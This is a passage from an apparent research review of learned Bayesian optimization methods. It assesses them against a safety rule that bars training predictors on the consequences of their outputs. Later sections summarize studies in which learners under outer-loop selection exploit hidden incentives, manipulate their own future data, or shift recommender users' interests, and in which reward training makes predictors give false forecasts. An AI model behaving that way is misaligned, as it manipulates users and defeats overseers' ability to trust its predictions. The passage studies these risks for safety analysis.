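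The experiments covered the four HPO-B search spaces with three or fewer inputs, where the ordinary network was weak and the new one was easiest to train. At each step, the program chose at random, with equal probability, between the knowledge gradient and expected improvement. This did considerably better than expected improvement alone, but the evidence is thin because it covers four small search spaces and a mixture of two rules.

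*α-PFN* (2026) applies the idea to entropy search, a family of acquisition functions that score a trial by its expected information gain about the optimum. Let $I$ stand for the optimum's location, its value, or both. The score is

$$\alpha(x) = H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[H\big[p(y \mid x, D, I)\big]\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy. If the outcome at $x$ would become much easier to predict once someone revealed the optimum, then the two are closely linked, and measuring the outcome gives a lot of information about the optimum.

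On a real problem nobody can reveal the optimum. Conventional software therefore draws many functions from a Gaussian process, finds the maximum of each one and averages the results, with further approximations along the way. On a synthetic function, the program can find the optimum beforehand. The α-PFN team trains two networks:

1. A base network learns ordinary predictions, but in some training examples it also receives the optimum's location, its value, or both as an extra data point.
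2. For a synthetic dataset and an input $x$, the program runs the base network with and without the optimum. The drop in entropy is one sample of the information gain.
3. A second network, the α-PFN, learns to predict this drop from the dataset and $x$ alone.

Each target in step 3 depends on one particular optimum, but many optima fit the same data. The α-PFN minimizes its loss by outputting the whole distribution of drops, and if the base network is accurate, the mean of that distribution is the entropy search score. The information-gain estimator in the Scientist AI proposal learns an average from single samples in much the same way.

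The team compared the α-PFN with Gaussian-process software that used the same prior, so they expected it to be faster but not to achieve lower regret. The optimization results were often close. The version that targets the optimum's value often lost to its Gaussian-process counterpart on HPO-B, while the version that targets both value and location was the most consistent on real tuning tasks. The α-PFN was between 1.6 and more than 72 times faster, cutting the computation for a run on one HPO-B search space from 100 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Expected improvement also performed well, especially on HPO-B, so these tests do not show that a user should prefer entropy search. The α-PFN must also be retrained for every new prior.

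In both designs, a person writes the criterion and the network only calculates it faster. A conventional program still searches for the input with the highest score.

### Predicting where the optimum is

Sutter, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling*, removed the search as well. Their method, FIBO, trains a network to output a probability distribution for the location $x_*$ of the optimum, given the data so far. The loss is

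$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(x_* \mid D)\big],$$

the same log loss as for a prior-fitted network, with the optimum's location in place of a hidden outcome. The same argument therefore applies, and the loss is lowest when the network's distribution equals the true posterior distribution of the optimum.

Drawing one location from that distribution and trying it is Thompson sampling, without the usual steps of drawing a whole function and finding its maximum. An encoder taken from PFNs4BO summarizes the data, and a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into samples from a learned distribution, produces the next input. For a batch of 50 trials, the program draws 50 locations.

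Training needs functions whose optimum is known. Sutter and colleagues draw functions from a Gaussian process and locate each maximum with a gradient search from several starting points. This takes a lot of computation, but they do it only once and can pair each function with many different datasets. *You can just predict the optimum*, a blog post about a related network called ACE, describes a shortcut for generating such functions for minimization problems. The program first picks the location and value of the minimum, then draws a random function through that point. It reflects any part of the function below the chosen value upward and adds a shallow bowl centered on the chosen location, which guarantees that the minimum is at the chosen point.

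In FIBO's results, the shortcut reduces optimization quality only slightly. Each score below is the fraction of the gap between the best starting point and the optimum that a method had closed after 200 trials, run in batches of ten.

| Problems | Gaussian process, log expected improvement | PFNs4BO | FIBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from FIBO's training prior | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Standard test functions | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
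| Chemistry tasks | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Sutter and colleagues found that FIBO took 0.14 seconds to compute on the chemistry tasks, compared with 12 seconds for the Gaussian process and 54 for PFNs4BO. The differences in score on those tasks were not statistically significant, although FIBO trailed by 0.05 with batches of 20.

A second group has since built the same kind of network with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (Park, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first trains the network on a Gaussian-process prior and compares it with ordinary Thompson sampling under that prior. The two performed similarly with 4 and 8 inputs, and the network did slightly worse with 16.

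Next, for each of three standard test functions, Park and colleagues trained one network on randomized versions of that function and others on general-purpose functions. Surprisingly, the specialized network usually did worse. They explain that the true optimum is very hard to find under the specialized network's more accurate prior, so Thompson sampling keeps exploring for longer than a short campaign allows. A less accurate prior leads the search to a good local peak instead. More accurate predictions did not lead to better choices because the network predicts where the optimum is without taking into account how many trials remain.

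A program can also fail in the opposite way, by repeatedly testing the same region. According to the blog post on ACE, this may happen when the program draws from the predicted distribution of the optimum's location, which tends to concentrate around the best point so far. The post recommends first sampling a value better than any result so far, and then sampling a location on the assumption that the optimum has that value. ACE can supply both distributions, but a person wrote the rule that combines them.

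### Predicting which candidate is best

Geminiani and Klein go furthest, because the network's output in IQS-BO is a score for every available choice. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a function $f$ from the prior and produces a dataset $D$ of noisy measurements, arranged to resemble a campaign in progress.
2. It builds a set $C$ of candidate inputs $c_1, \dots, c_M$, using only the dataset and random numbers.
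3. It evaluates $f$ without noise at every candidate and records the index of the best one, $J^* = \arg\max_k f(c_k)$.
4. The network receives $D$ and $C$ and returns a probability $p_\theta(j \mid D, C)$ for each candidate.
5. The program calculates the loss $-\log p_\theta(J^* \mid D, C)$ and adjusts the weights.

At each step of a real campaign, the program draws a fresh set of candidates and runs the network once. The user has no acquisition function to choose or maximize.

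The proof that this loss leads to a meaningful probability is short. Let

$$\pi_j = P(J^* = j \mid D, C)$$

be the true posterior probability that candidate $j$ is the best of the set. Now hold one dataset and one candidate set fixed. Many functions from the prior fit that dataset, and the best candidate differs from function to function. Candidate $j$ is the correct answer in a share $\pi_j$ of them, so the average loss is

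$$-\sum_j \pi_j \log p_\theta(j \mid D, C).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$ splits this into two parts:

$$-\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j \;+\; \sum_j \pi_j \log \frac{\pi_j}{p_\theta(j \mid D, C)} \;=\; H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

Averaging over all datasets and candidate sets gives the full training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\theta)\big].$$

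As in the proof for prior-fitted networks, the network's weights affect only the Kullback–Leibler term of the loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal $\pi$. Lowering the loss therefore moves the predictions toward the true probability that each candidate is the best.

Step 2 matters for the proof because the program builds the candidate set without using $f$, so the set contains no information about the function beyond what is in the data. If the program always included the true optimum in the set, the candidates would reveal information about $f$ that is unavailable in a real campaign.

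IQS-BO differs from a prior-fitted network only in what it predicts. It predicts the winner of a comparison, and the program acts on that prediction directly.

### The aim inside the label

The two candidates from the first section, A with a prediction of 1.05 ± 0.05 and B with 0.9 ± 0.4, show the effect of this change. If their outcomes are independent, A's outcome minus B's has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.403, so A beats B with probability $\Phi(0.372)$, or about 0.65. A network that matched the target exactly would select A, while expected improvement selects B.

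The label records which candidate wins but not by how much, so B's rare large gains count no more than narrow wins. Whoever chose the label has decided what makes a trial good, even though training uses no reward and deployment uses no utility function.

The chemist's problem shows this more sharply. All four quantities below are predictions that a network can learn from synthetic data.

| Predicted quantity | Recipe S | Each of the ten | Recipe P | Next trial |
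|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the record | 2 | 1 | 0 | S |
| Knowledge gradient | 0 | 0.8 | 8 | P |
| Information about the optimum's location, in bits | 0 | 0.47 | 3.32 | P |
| Probability of being best | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | One of the ten |

With two trials left, testing two of the ten recipes gains 2 points on average, compared with 2.8 for expected improvement and 10 for starting with P. Choosing by the probability of being best never favors P, because P itself cannot be the best. Geminiani and Klein acknowledge that their objective covers only one step ahead.

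The other candidates in the set also affect the answer. Suppose there are four independent candidates like B instead of one. A is now the best of the five with probability about 0.18, and each of the others is with probability about 0.21, so the exact target would favor one of the uncertain candidates. Each candidate's expected improvement stays the same.

IQS-BO's network cannot reproduce this shift because it scores each candidate without taking the others as input. The odds between A and B are therefore the same in every set, and the network can only approximate the true probabilities. Geminiani and Klein measured the error on functions from a Gaussian process, for which they could calculate the exact probabilities. With ten measurements, the network's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact probabilities was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for sampling from a Gaussian process with fitted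 settings. With 80 measurements, the Gaussian process was slightly better. The network's approximation error is probably too small to explain much of the method's performance, good or bad.

### What a fixed rule costs

IQS-BO comes in three versions. One takes only the raw data, one also takes the internal states and predictions of a frozen PFNs4BO network, and one also takes the predictions of a Gaussian process refitted at every step. Geminiani and Klein trained them on two priors, the HEBO-style prior of PFNs4BO and a broader mixture. The mixture adds functions with narrow peaks, functions with plateaus and sharp steps, and functions that vary faster in some regions than in others, all of which an ordinary Gaussian process models poorly.

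The main tests used ten three-input problems, including standard test functions and simulations based on real chemistry experiments. Each run started from 10, 20 or 40 measurements and proposed two trials at a time. There were 90 random seeds per problem, for a total of 900 paired runs in which the methods started from the same points on the same problem.

The table shows the share of these runs, each starting from 40 measurements, in which the raw-data version of IQS-BO ended with lower regret than the method it was compared with.

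| Opponent | IQS-BO trained on the HEBO-style prior | IQS-BO trained on the mixture prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, log expected improvement | 69% | 80% |
| PFNs4BO, HEBO-style prior | 83% | 92% |
| FIBO | 88% | 94% |
| ZeroShotOpt | 84% | 93% |
| TabPFN, expected improvement | 50% | 67% |

The comparison with PFNs4BO in the middle column holds the prior fixed. PFNs4BO predicts outcomes and leaves the choice to expected improvement, while IQS-BO predicts the best candidate. IQS-BO won 83 percent of runs, and 75 percent when the runs started from 10 measurements. PFNs4BO often did well early in a campaign, but IQS-BO reached better solutions by the end. When Geminiani and Klein retrained PFNs4BO on the mixture prior too, its average final rank among nine methods was 5.8, compared with 3.0 for IQS-BO.

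A stricter test uses the same predictor on both sides. The version of IQS-BO that takes the frozen PFNs4BO network as input beat the same network with expected improvement in 60 to 75 percent of runs, depending on the number of starting measurements. But it won only about 40 percent of runs against TabPFN with expected improvement, so a better predictor with a textbook rule did better than a weaker predictor with a learned choice.

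In the cleanest experiment on fixed rules, Geminiani and Klein kept the Gaussian process surrogate, the candidate sets and the method of picking pairs, and replaced only the network with one of six standard rules: expected improvement, probability of improvement, upper confidence bound, Thompson sampling, the knowledge gradient, and an entropy search that targets the optimum's value. The network, trained on the mixture prior, ended with lower regret than each rule in 61 to 79 percent of paired runs, except that upper confidence bound tied with it in runs that started from 10 or 20 measurements. The tie occurred only with the best exploration setting, which the researchers picked after seeing the results.

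This looks like a substantial cost for using a fixed rule, but three other results in the same paper point to a smaller one.

The advantage depends on the training prior. When Geminiani and Klein trained the same network on the HEBO-style prior of Gaussian-process functions, it did only slightly better than expected improvement on final regret and worse on average regret. Upper confidence bound outperformed the network.

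The network can also correct the surrogate's errors. A fixed rule receives only the Gaussian process's predictions, while the network also receives the raw measurements and has trained on plateaus and narrow peaks that the Gaussian process fits badly. To check this, the researchers kept the network's target but calculated it conventionally, by drawing thousands of functions from the Gaussian process and counting how often each candidate was the best. On states from real runs, the raw-data version of IQS-BO selected the truly best candidate 26 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for the conventional calculation. Both methods had the same target, so the gap came from their predictions. The conventional calculation caught up when the program selected the best of ten kernels at every step, but this took about 50 times as much computation.

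Some of the gain over ordinary Gaussian-process software comes from the candidate sets. In IQS-BO, 30 percent of the candidates are slightly modified copies of the three best inputs so far, and the rest cover the search space. With these sets, upper confidence bound beat the standard software about as often as the network did, although the network had the lowest average final regret. Without the modified copies, the network and all six rules lost to the standard software. So whoever writes the candidate generator makes part of the choice before the network runs.

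### Changing the target

Geminiani and Klein also changed one part of IQS-BO at a time. The table gives the share of paired runs in which the original ended with lower regret than the altered version, so a figure above 50 percent means the change made the method worse.

| Change to IQS-BO | 10 starting measurements | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the size of the improvement | 84.7% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
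| Use only candidates spread over the search space | 84.2% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| Weight candidates by their value instead of naming one winner | 60.9% | 57.7% | 58.7% |
| Take the top two candidates from a single pass | 59.2% | 57.9% | 55.6% |
| Use 128 candidates | 57.9% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| Use 2,048 candidates | 48.3% | 46.4% | 50.3% |

The most important comparison is in the first row, where the network has the same architecture and trains on the same functions. It predicts how far each candidate would exceed the best result so far, so it approximates expected improvement. It lost about 85 percent of runs. Both networks are pure predictors, so changing the prediction target alone made a large difference to the search.

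However, this figure overstates how much worse expected improvement is as a selection rule. Once a campaign has found a good point, nearly every candidate has an improvement of zero, so the network has little to learn from and may have learned this target badly. Expected improvement calculated from the Gaussian process lost by a smaller margin, though it was compared with a different version of IQS-BO. According to Geminiani and Klein, the network trained on improvement kept exploring for too long.

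The original network stops exploring at about the right time, even though its loss has no term for exploration and the raw-data version receives no estimate of uncertainty. With few measurements, many functions fit the data and a large share of them peak in untested regions, so the probability of being best spreads over those regions. Each new measurement rules out some of the functions, and the probability concentrates around the best results.

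To measure this, the researchers fitted a Gaussian process to the same data and found the weight $w$ for which $\mu + w\sigma$ best reproduced each method's choices, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the process's predicted mean and standard deviation. A weight of zero means choosing the highest predicted value and ignoring uncertainty. For IQS-BO, $w$ fell from 0.56 after 10 measurements to 0.04 after 100. The weight that best identified the truly best candidates fell in much the same way. The weights for Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound fell similarly, while those for expected improvement and the knowledge gradient declined slowly.

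This fading depends on the number of measurements, not on the number of trials left. Given the same measurements, IQS-BO would make the same choice with one trial left as with 50. NAP, the policy that Maraval and colleagues trained with reward, receives the remaining budget as an input. IQS-BO still beat NAP in 84 to 93 percent of paired runs, but NAP was designed to learn from related problems, and in this comparison it had trained on a generic family of Gaussian-process functions.

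### Large batches, many inputs and unfamiliar functions

The advantage of learning the choice is clearest when a laboratory runs many experiments at once. Standard rules score one trial at a time, so they need extra steps to keep a batch from clustering around one promising input. IQS-BO selects the inputs in a batch one by one and marks each as pending. During training, a later pick counts only if the earlier picks missed the best candidate, which encourages the network to choose more varied inputs.

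With batches of 10, 20 and 50 on seven of the problems, IQS-BO covered more than 90 percent of the distance to the optimum on average after 200 trials. Its lead over the best competing method grew with the batch size. IQS-BO proposed all the trials of a run in about one second, while the Gaussian process took 38 to 68 times longer. But the network has to be trained for the batch size it will use. A version trained on pairs covered only 44 percent of the distance with batches of 50.

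Geminiani and Klein also compared IQS-BO with methods built for large search spaces, on problems with 20 to 200 inputs and 700 trials per run. The raw-data version and a version that takes TabPFN's predictions as input had the two best average ranks at every problem size. But TabPFN with expected improvement had the lowest average regret with up to 100 inputs, because it did far better on one function. IQS-BO proposed each trial in less than a tenth of a second, roughly 10 to 100 times faster than the methods that use a surrogate.

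Two further sets of functions tested whether a network trained on synthetic functions also works on unfamiliar ones. One was a standard collection that ranges from very smooth to discontinuous. IQS-BO trained on the mixture prior beat a Gaussian process in 60 to 74 percent of runs. The version trained on the HEBO-style prior was about level with the Gaussian process, although almost none of the functions resembled its training data. On functions drawn from the HEBO-style prior itself, however, the Gaussian process was ahead of every learned method.

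### Does a good predictor make the rule irrelevant?

These results seem to conflict with Rogers and Ponnada's finding that expected improvement and upper confidence bound are interchangeable when TabPFN supplies well-calibrated predictions. Two differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. First, Rogers and Ponnada tested finite tables of tuning results, where many searches reached the same final score whatever rule they used. Geminiani and Klein tested continuous problems, some with very narrow peaks, where small refinements near the best point still lower the regret. Second, Geminiani and Klein gave the six rules a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, on functions that such a model often fits poorly. Rogers and Ponnada would expect rules to differ in that situation.

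The learned choice had almost no advantage over expected improvement when the Gaussian process matched the functions that the network had trained on. This agrees with the Amazon result and with the comparison in which TabPFN tied with the raw-data version of IQS-BO trained on the narrower prior.

Other evidence shows that the rule can still matter. In *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery*, the best rule changed from campaign to campaign and could be identified only from the results, so a chemist starting a new campaign wouldn't know which rule to use. Lee and colleagues compared rules on a fixed neural surrogate and found that even the most robust rule that used uncertainty had roughly twice the regret of simply picking the highest prediction.

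IQS-BO also has limits. All of its results come from two researchers at one institute, who had to write their own version of FIBO because no public code existed. Each network works for only one number of inputs and one batch size, and can select only from the finite set of candidates that the program offers. Most of the test problems are mathematical functions, and none is a live laboratory campaign.

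The experiments suggest that a fixed rule loses little performance when the predictor fits the problem. When the predictor fits badly, a network trained to pick the best candidate recovers some of the lost performance. In the test with ten kernels, however, a better-fitting predictor recovered about as much. Speed and large batches are stronger practical reasons to learn the choice this way.

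## Which designs are trained on the consequences of their choices

Bengio and colleagues rule out any training signal that favors a Predictor because of what happens when someone uses its answers. They wrote this rule for a general system that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. They did not apply it to Bayesian optimizers, and doing so takes some interpretation.

An optimizer's outputs are the trials it chooses, or the numbers that decide the choice. Their consequences are the results of those trials and the data they leave for later choices. A design is trained on these consequences if a different output during training would have changed something besides the accuracy of that output. A prior-fitted network doesn't meet this test, because the hidden outcome in the synthetic dataset stays the same whatever yield the network predicts. NAP, the policy that Maraval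 and colleagues trained with reward, does meet it. If NAP chooses a different candidate, it gets a different result, which determines its score.

| Design | What training scores the output against | Does training favor a network for the effects of its outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| PFN surrogate | An outcome drawn in advance | No |
| Knowledge-gradient network, α-PFN | The value of a trial that the training program picked | No |
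| FIBO | The location of the optimum, found in advance | No |
| IQS-BO | The best candidate, found in advance | No, for single trials |
| ZeroShotOpt | The next step in another optimizer's recorded run | No, but the user then asks for steps from the best runs |
| Scientist AI's experiment generator | The estimated information gain of the experiment it proposes | Yes, for predicted effects |
| POLAR | Known outcomes for the predictor, the rise in the record for the scoring head | Only the scoring head, one trial ahead |
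| NAP, PABBO, TAMO | Results over a whole simulated campaign | Yes |

### Forecasting a consequence and choosing for it

The networks that predict a trial's value satisfy the rule, even though they forecast the consequences of a choice, because their loss depends on whether the forecast is accurate and not on whether the predicted outcome is good. A network gets the same loss for correctly predicting that a trial will reveal nothing as for correctly predicting a breakthrough.

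FIBO and IQS-BO also pass, although a program acts directly on their outputs. It is less clear whether IQS-BO passes when it selects a batch. A later pick is credited only if the earlier picks missed the best candidate, so the network's own choices could shape its later training examples. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem when the Predictor trains on imagined futures that contain its own released forecasts. They let no training signal flow back through those forecasts, and the same precaution would work for batches.

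ZeroShotOpt is not, strictly speaking, trained on the consequences of its choices. It trains only to predict the next step of a recorded run, and the program supplies the goal at deployment by setting the target final regret to zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns about a similar method, in which a user repeatedly asks a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carries out the answers. That would make the whole system an agent, however its developers had trained the predictor.

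Scientist AI's own experiment generator breaks a literal reading of the rule against training on "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences, because its reward is the predicted effect of running the experiment it proposes. But the rule applies to the Predictor, and the generator is a separate network. The generator is also rewarded for knowledge, not for a high yield or any other state of the world. These are reasons to worry less about the generator, but it still isn't a pure predictor.

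For a single trial, training on a label and training on a reward can lead to the same choice. Take candidates A and B from the earlier example, where A is the better of the two with probability 0.65. IQS-BO's loss teaches a network to output 0.65 for A, and the program then tries A. Suppose the training program instead gave a reward of 1 whenever the network picked the better candidate. A network that picks A with probability $\pi$ would receive an average reward of $0.65\pi + 0.35(1-\pi)$, which is highest at $\pi = 1$, so it would also learn to try A. Only the network trained on the reward passes the rule, even though both lead to the same trial.

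The training signal still affects what people can check. They can compare the first network's forecast of 0.65 with the truth, but the second network's output shows only which candidate it picks. The difference grows when the reward covers several trials, because a choice is then rewarded for improving the data available to later choices.

### Reward earned in a simulator

NAP's training rewards came from tables of recorded results, and TAMO's came from synthetic functions. No laboratory result changed their weights during this training, so the reward was arguably harmless.

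*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* supports this argument. It contrasts an agent that changes the real world to raise its reward with a system whose training environment is purely computational. It considers reinforcement learning for tuning hyperparameters, which is almost exactly what NAP does, and concludes that each environment would stay "confined to the computer". A simulator of tuning runs contains no technician to persuade and no sensor to tamper with, so training cannot reinforce either behavior. The paper also accepts that narrow agents may be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough. NAP is narrow because it only scores a fixed list of candidates.

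The opposing argument is that the network's weights retain what it learned in training. Researchers train on problems that resemble real ones so that the learned behavior carries over. When a laboratory uses NAP, the network still chooses trials that tend to lead to a high record later, and the results are now real. A simulated campaign is also a prediction of a deployed one, so rewarding a network for its results in simulation seems to fall under "predicted" consequences.

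The same paper raises this worry about its own system, the Scientist AI, since an agent trained in simulation might still learn reward tampering. It argues that the Scientist AI differs from such an agent, not that simulation makes reinforcement learning safe. According to the paper, the Scientist AI has no explicit reward, maintains several hypotheses, has no memory between queries, and answers all kinds of questions instead of only those about reaching a goal. NAP, by contrast, has an explicit reward and answers one kind of question.

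The condition about memory is harder to apply. NAP's network stores nothing between calls, but the program passes it the whole history of the campaign each time. According to the paper, feeding a Scientist AI's outputs and new observations back into its next query can turn it into an agent. Every Bayesian optimization loop has this feedback, including one that pairs a PFN with expected improvement.

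The formal version of the rule, which uses shuffles of possible worlds, separates the designs differently. It concerns the future of the real world, so applying it to synthetic functions is only an analogy. If a Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero, turning every function upside down leaves the prior unchanged. But a reward for high results ranks a policy that finds peaks above a mirror-image policy that finds valleys equally well, so the objective contains a preference that the prior does not. A prior-fitted network passes this test because its mirror image, which flips the sign of the data, makes a prediction and flips the sign back, has exactly the same average loss.

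FIBO and IQS-BO pass the plain rule but fail the mirror test, because they are trained to locate the maximum but never the minimum. This also breaks Bengio and colleagues' requirement that the mix of training questions be symmetric. Neither network is rewarded for results, but their developers built the aim of finding the maximum into the training questions.

None of this seems dangerous for today's narrow optimizers. Simulated reward would matter much more if the selector were a general model that knew about laboratories, budgets and people, because it could pursue a high result in many more ways than picking from a list.

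### Letting consequences in through model selection

A surrogate with a purely predictive loss can still depend partly on the results of its choices, as in PFNs4BO. Its HEBO-style prior has settings that determine how smooth and how variable the synthetic functions are, and its prior based on random neural networks has settings such as the number of layers and the share of weights set to zero. Müller and colleagues tried many settings of each prior and kept the ones whose networks ranked best, on average, at optimization on seven search spaces set aside from HPO-B, the benchmark of recorded tuning results.

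The team therefore trained each network to predict, but selected the final version by the results of the trials it led to. The rule covers this selection because it applies to the choice among saved versions as well as to the loss. The team also kept expected improvement as the acquisition function because it had done best on the same seven spaces. On the test spaces, upper confidence bound had the same average regret, 0.053, and a slightly better average rank.

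By contrast, they chose the learning rate by the lowest training loss, a purely predictive criterion. They could have chosen the prior similarly, by how well each network predicted the recorded outcomes. That might have reduced performance somewhat, since Lee and colleagues found that surrogates with better-calibrated uncertainty tended to have higher regret.

This kind of selection has a weak influence compared with reinforcement learning. Suppose a team trains $k$ networks, each with probability $p$ of having some unwanted property, and keeps one. Whatever criterion the team uses, the chance that the kept network has the property is at most $kp$, because it can have the property only if at least one of the $k$ networks does. Choosing among 100 versions can raise the risk at most a hundredfold, for example from one in a billion to one in ten million. The multiplier $k$ works like the enrichment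 factor in the Scientist AI safety bound, but unlike that factor, it can be found by counting the versions.

However, the limit grows quickly when selection repeats. If a team copies the best fifth of its networks over the worst fifth after every round, a property found only in the best fifth can double its share each time, so ten rounds could multiply a rare property's share by about 1,000.

### When an outer loop changes what a predictor learns

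*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how repeated selection affects predictors that can influence their own data. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behavior changes the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

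An incentive is called hidden when a learner could do better by exploiting it but does not learn to. The training procedure alone can hide an incentive, and changing the procedure can reveal it.

Their first test is a prediction problem with two random targets, both with a mean of zero. The learner is scored on squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target becomes perfectly predictable at the next step.

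Suppose both targets have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average total error of 2 at every step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second target raises its error to about 1.25 but lowers the error on the first to zero, so the total is also about 1.25. A learner can therefore cut its total error by more than a third by making a prediction it has no evidence for.

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this trick, because each step only reduces the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. They ranked each learner by its own loss at the last step of each interval. With large populations, the learners often began to predict more than 0.5, even though the loss function had not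 changed. A learner that happened to make its later predictions easier scored better, so the outer loop copied it.

In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1, so always defecting earns −0.5 per round and always cooperating earns 0. The researchers set the learner to value only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it is a sign that the learner is investing in later rounds, which the designers wanted it to ignore.

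Learners without an outer loop defected as intended, while those in large populations often cooperated. Some cooperated even when selection took place after every step, when the outer loop could not have optimized over a longer horizon than the learner. The researchers suspected a second cause, that a learner's current behavior is correlated with its recent behavior. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to receive the higher reward.

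They checked this with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, with no outer loop. If both previous moves were equally common, defection would average 0 and cooperation −0.5, so the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets −0.5 for defecting after defection and 0 for cooperating after cooperation. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses this result to show that training can reward effects on later episodes even when the algorithm is designed to ignore later rewards.

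The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the future easier then mostly helps whichever learner comes next. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, but cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and selection after every step.

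It did not work in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender in which showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. With 20 learners and selection every ten steps, the recommenders became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user. The extra shift appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60 percent, so a weak system could pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

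The researchers deliberately built the incentive into these toy environments. PFNs4BO's selection also differed because its seven search spaces consisted of recorded results that no network could alter, so it could favor good optimizers but not networks that made their own data easier to predict. The toy experiment more closely resembles a company running several versions of a predictor in live laboratories and keeping the one with the best record.

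Bayesian optimization can be such an outer loop, since one of its main uses is tuning other models. Krueger and colleagues note that Bayesian optimization has less control than population-based training, which copies the learners' weights as well as their settings. But an engineer who used it to tune a Predictor's settings on results after deployment would still break the rule.

### Retraining on data that the predictor selected

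In an ordinary campaign, such as the Zurich catalyst search, the surrogate learns from trials selected using its own earlier predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which a deployed model changes the inputs in its data but not how they relate to outcomes, from concept shift, in which that relationship changes too. A catalyst search causes only covariate shift, because predicting a high yield for a recipe changes how often the team tests it but not how the metals behave. A recommender can cause both, which makes its influence on its own data harder to see.

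The rule allows refitting, which adds later observations to the dataset for a new training run. Bengio and colleagues point out that a network gains nothing in the current run by manipulating future data collection, because that run's dataset is fixed.

Retraining can still change what a model predicts about the world, even when the model gets no reward for causing the change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which developers fit a model, deploy it, and see the data distribution shift in response. Suppose an event happens 20 percent of the time when nobody forecasts it, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to its frequency. A model trained on the original data forecasts 20 percent, and the frequency rises to 30 percent. The retrained model forecasts 30 percent, and the frequency rises to 35 percent. With further retraining, the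 frequency approaches 40 percent, twice its original level, although each model simply fits its data. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes that such retraining settles at a fixed point only under certain conditions. If each point in the forecast added 1.5 points to the frequency, the forecasts would keep climbing instead.

In a laboratory, predictions don't change a recipe's yield, but a wrong prediction can persist because the loop never tests it. Suppose recipe A yields 1.0, and recipe B would yield 1.5 but the surrogate predicts 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A rule that always tries the highest prediction keeps choosing A, and refitting to more measurements of A does little to correct the error about B. Upper confidence bound with $\kappa = 1$ gives B a score of 1.1, so it would try B and find the error.

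Krueger and colleagues describe a medical case in which the same kind of error could lead to deaths. A model predicted a low risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. Treating them less aggressively based on this prediction would have removed the reason for their low risk.

A prior-fitted network doesn't change its weights during a campaign, since it receives new results as input. But if developers retrain it between campaigns and keep whichever version led to the best yields, that outer loop selects the network based on the consequences of its choices.

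### Training a predictor for good decisions

Ordinary training gives a surrogate's errors on hopeless recipes as much weight as its errors on promising ones. One alternative is to train the surrogate to make predictions that lead to good decisions. Whether this breaks the rule depends on the training method.

Giving extra weight to certain questions does little harm. If the training program counts errors on promising recipes double, the loss is still lowest when the network gives the true probability for every recipe. The network can't avoid all errors, but the weighting leads it to make fewer of them on promising recipes, where they matter most.

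Giving extra weight to certain answers is different. Suppose a recipe has a 30 percent chance of a high yield, and the program counts the loss double whenever the yield turns out to be high. The average loss for a forecast $q$ is then

$$-2(0.3)\ln q - 0.7\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6/1.3$, or about 46 percent. The network learns to exaggerate. This is the doubled class weight that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts as a preference. The distortion is at least predictable, and someone who knows the weight can undo it.

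Training the predictor by reward can produce distortions that are not easy to undo. Iwata's 2021 system trains its predictor this way, although it looks like the conservative design, which combines a learned predictor with a readable rule.

The chemist's problem shows that training on reward could, in principle, reinforce a false forecast because the forecast leads the formula to better choices. With two trials left and accurate predictions, expected improvement never tries recipe P, which only reveals which other recipe is good, and it gains 2.8 points on average. If the predictor wrongly gives P a 30 percent chance of gaining 10 points, expected improvement scores P at 3 and the safe recipe S at 2. It therefore tries P, then picks the good recipe and gains 10 points.

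The rule is meant to prevent this. The formula would still be readable, but its inputs would no longer be forecasts, so reading it would not reveal why the system chose P. NAP also lets reward train its predictor. POLAR doesn't, and it performed better as a result, so keeping the predictor's outputs as forecasts need not lead to worse choices.

### Direct and amortized optimization

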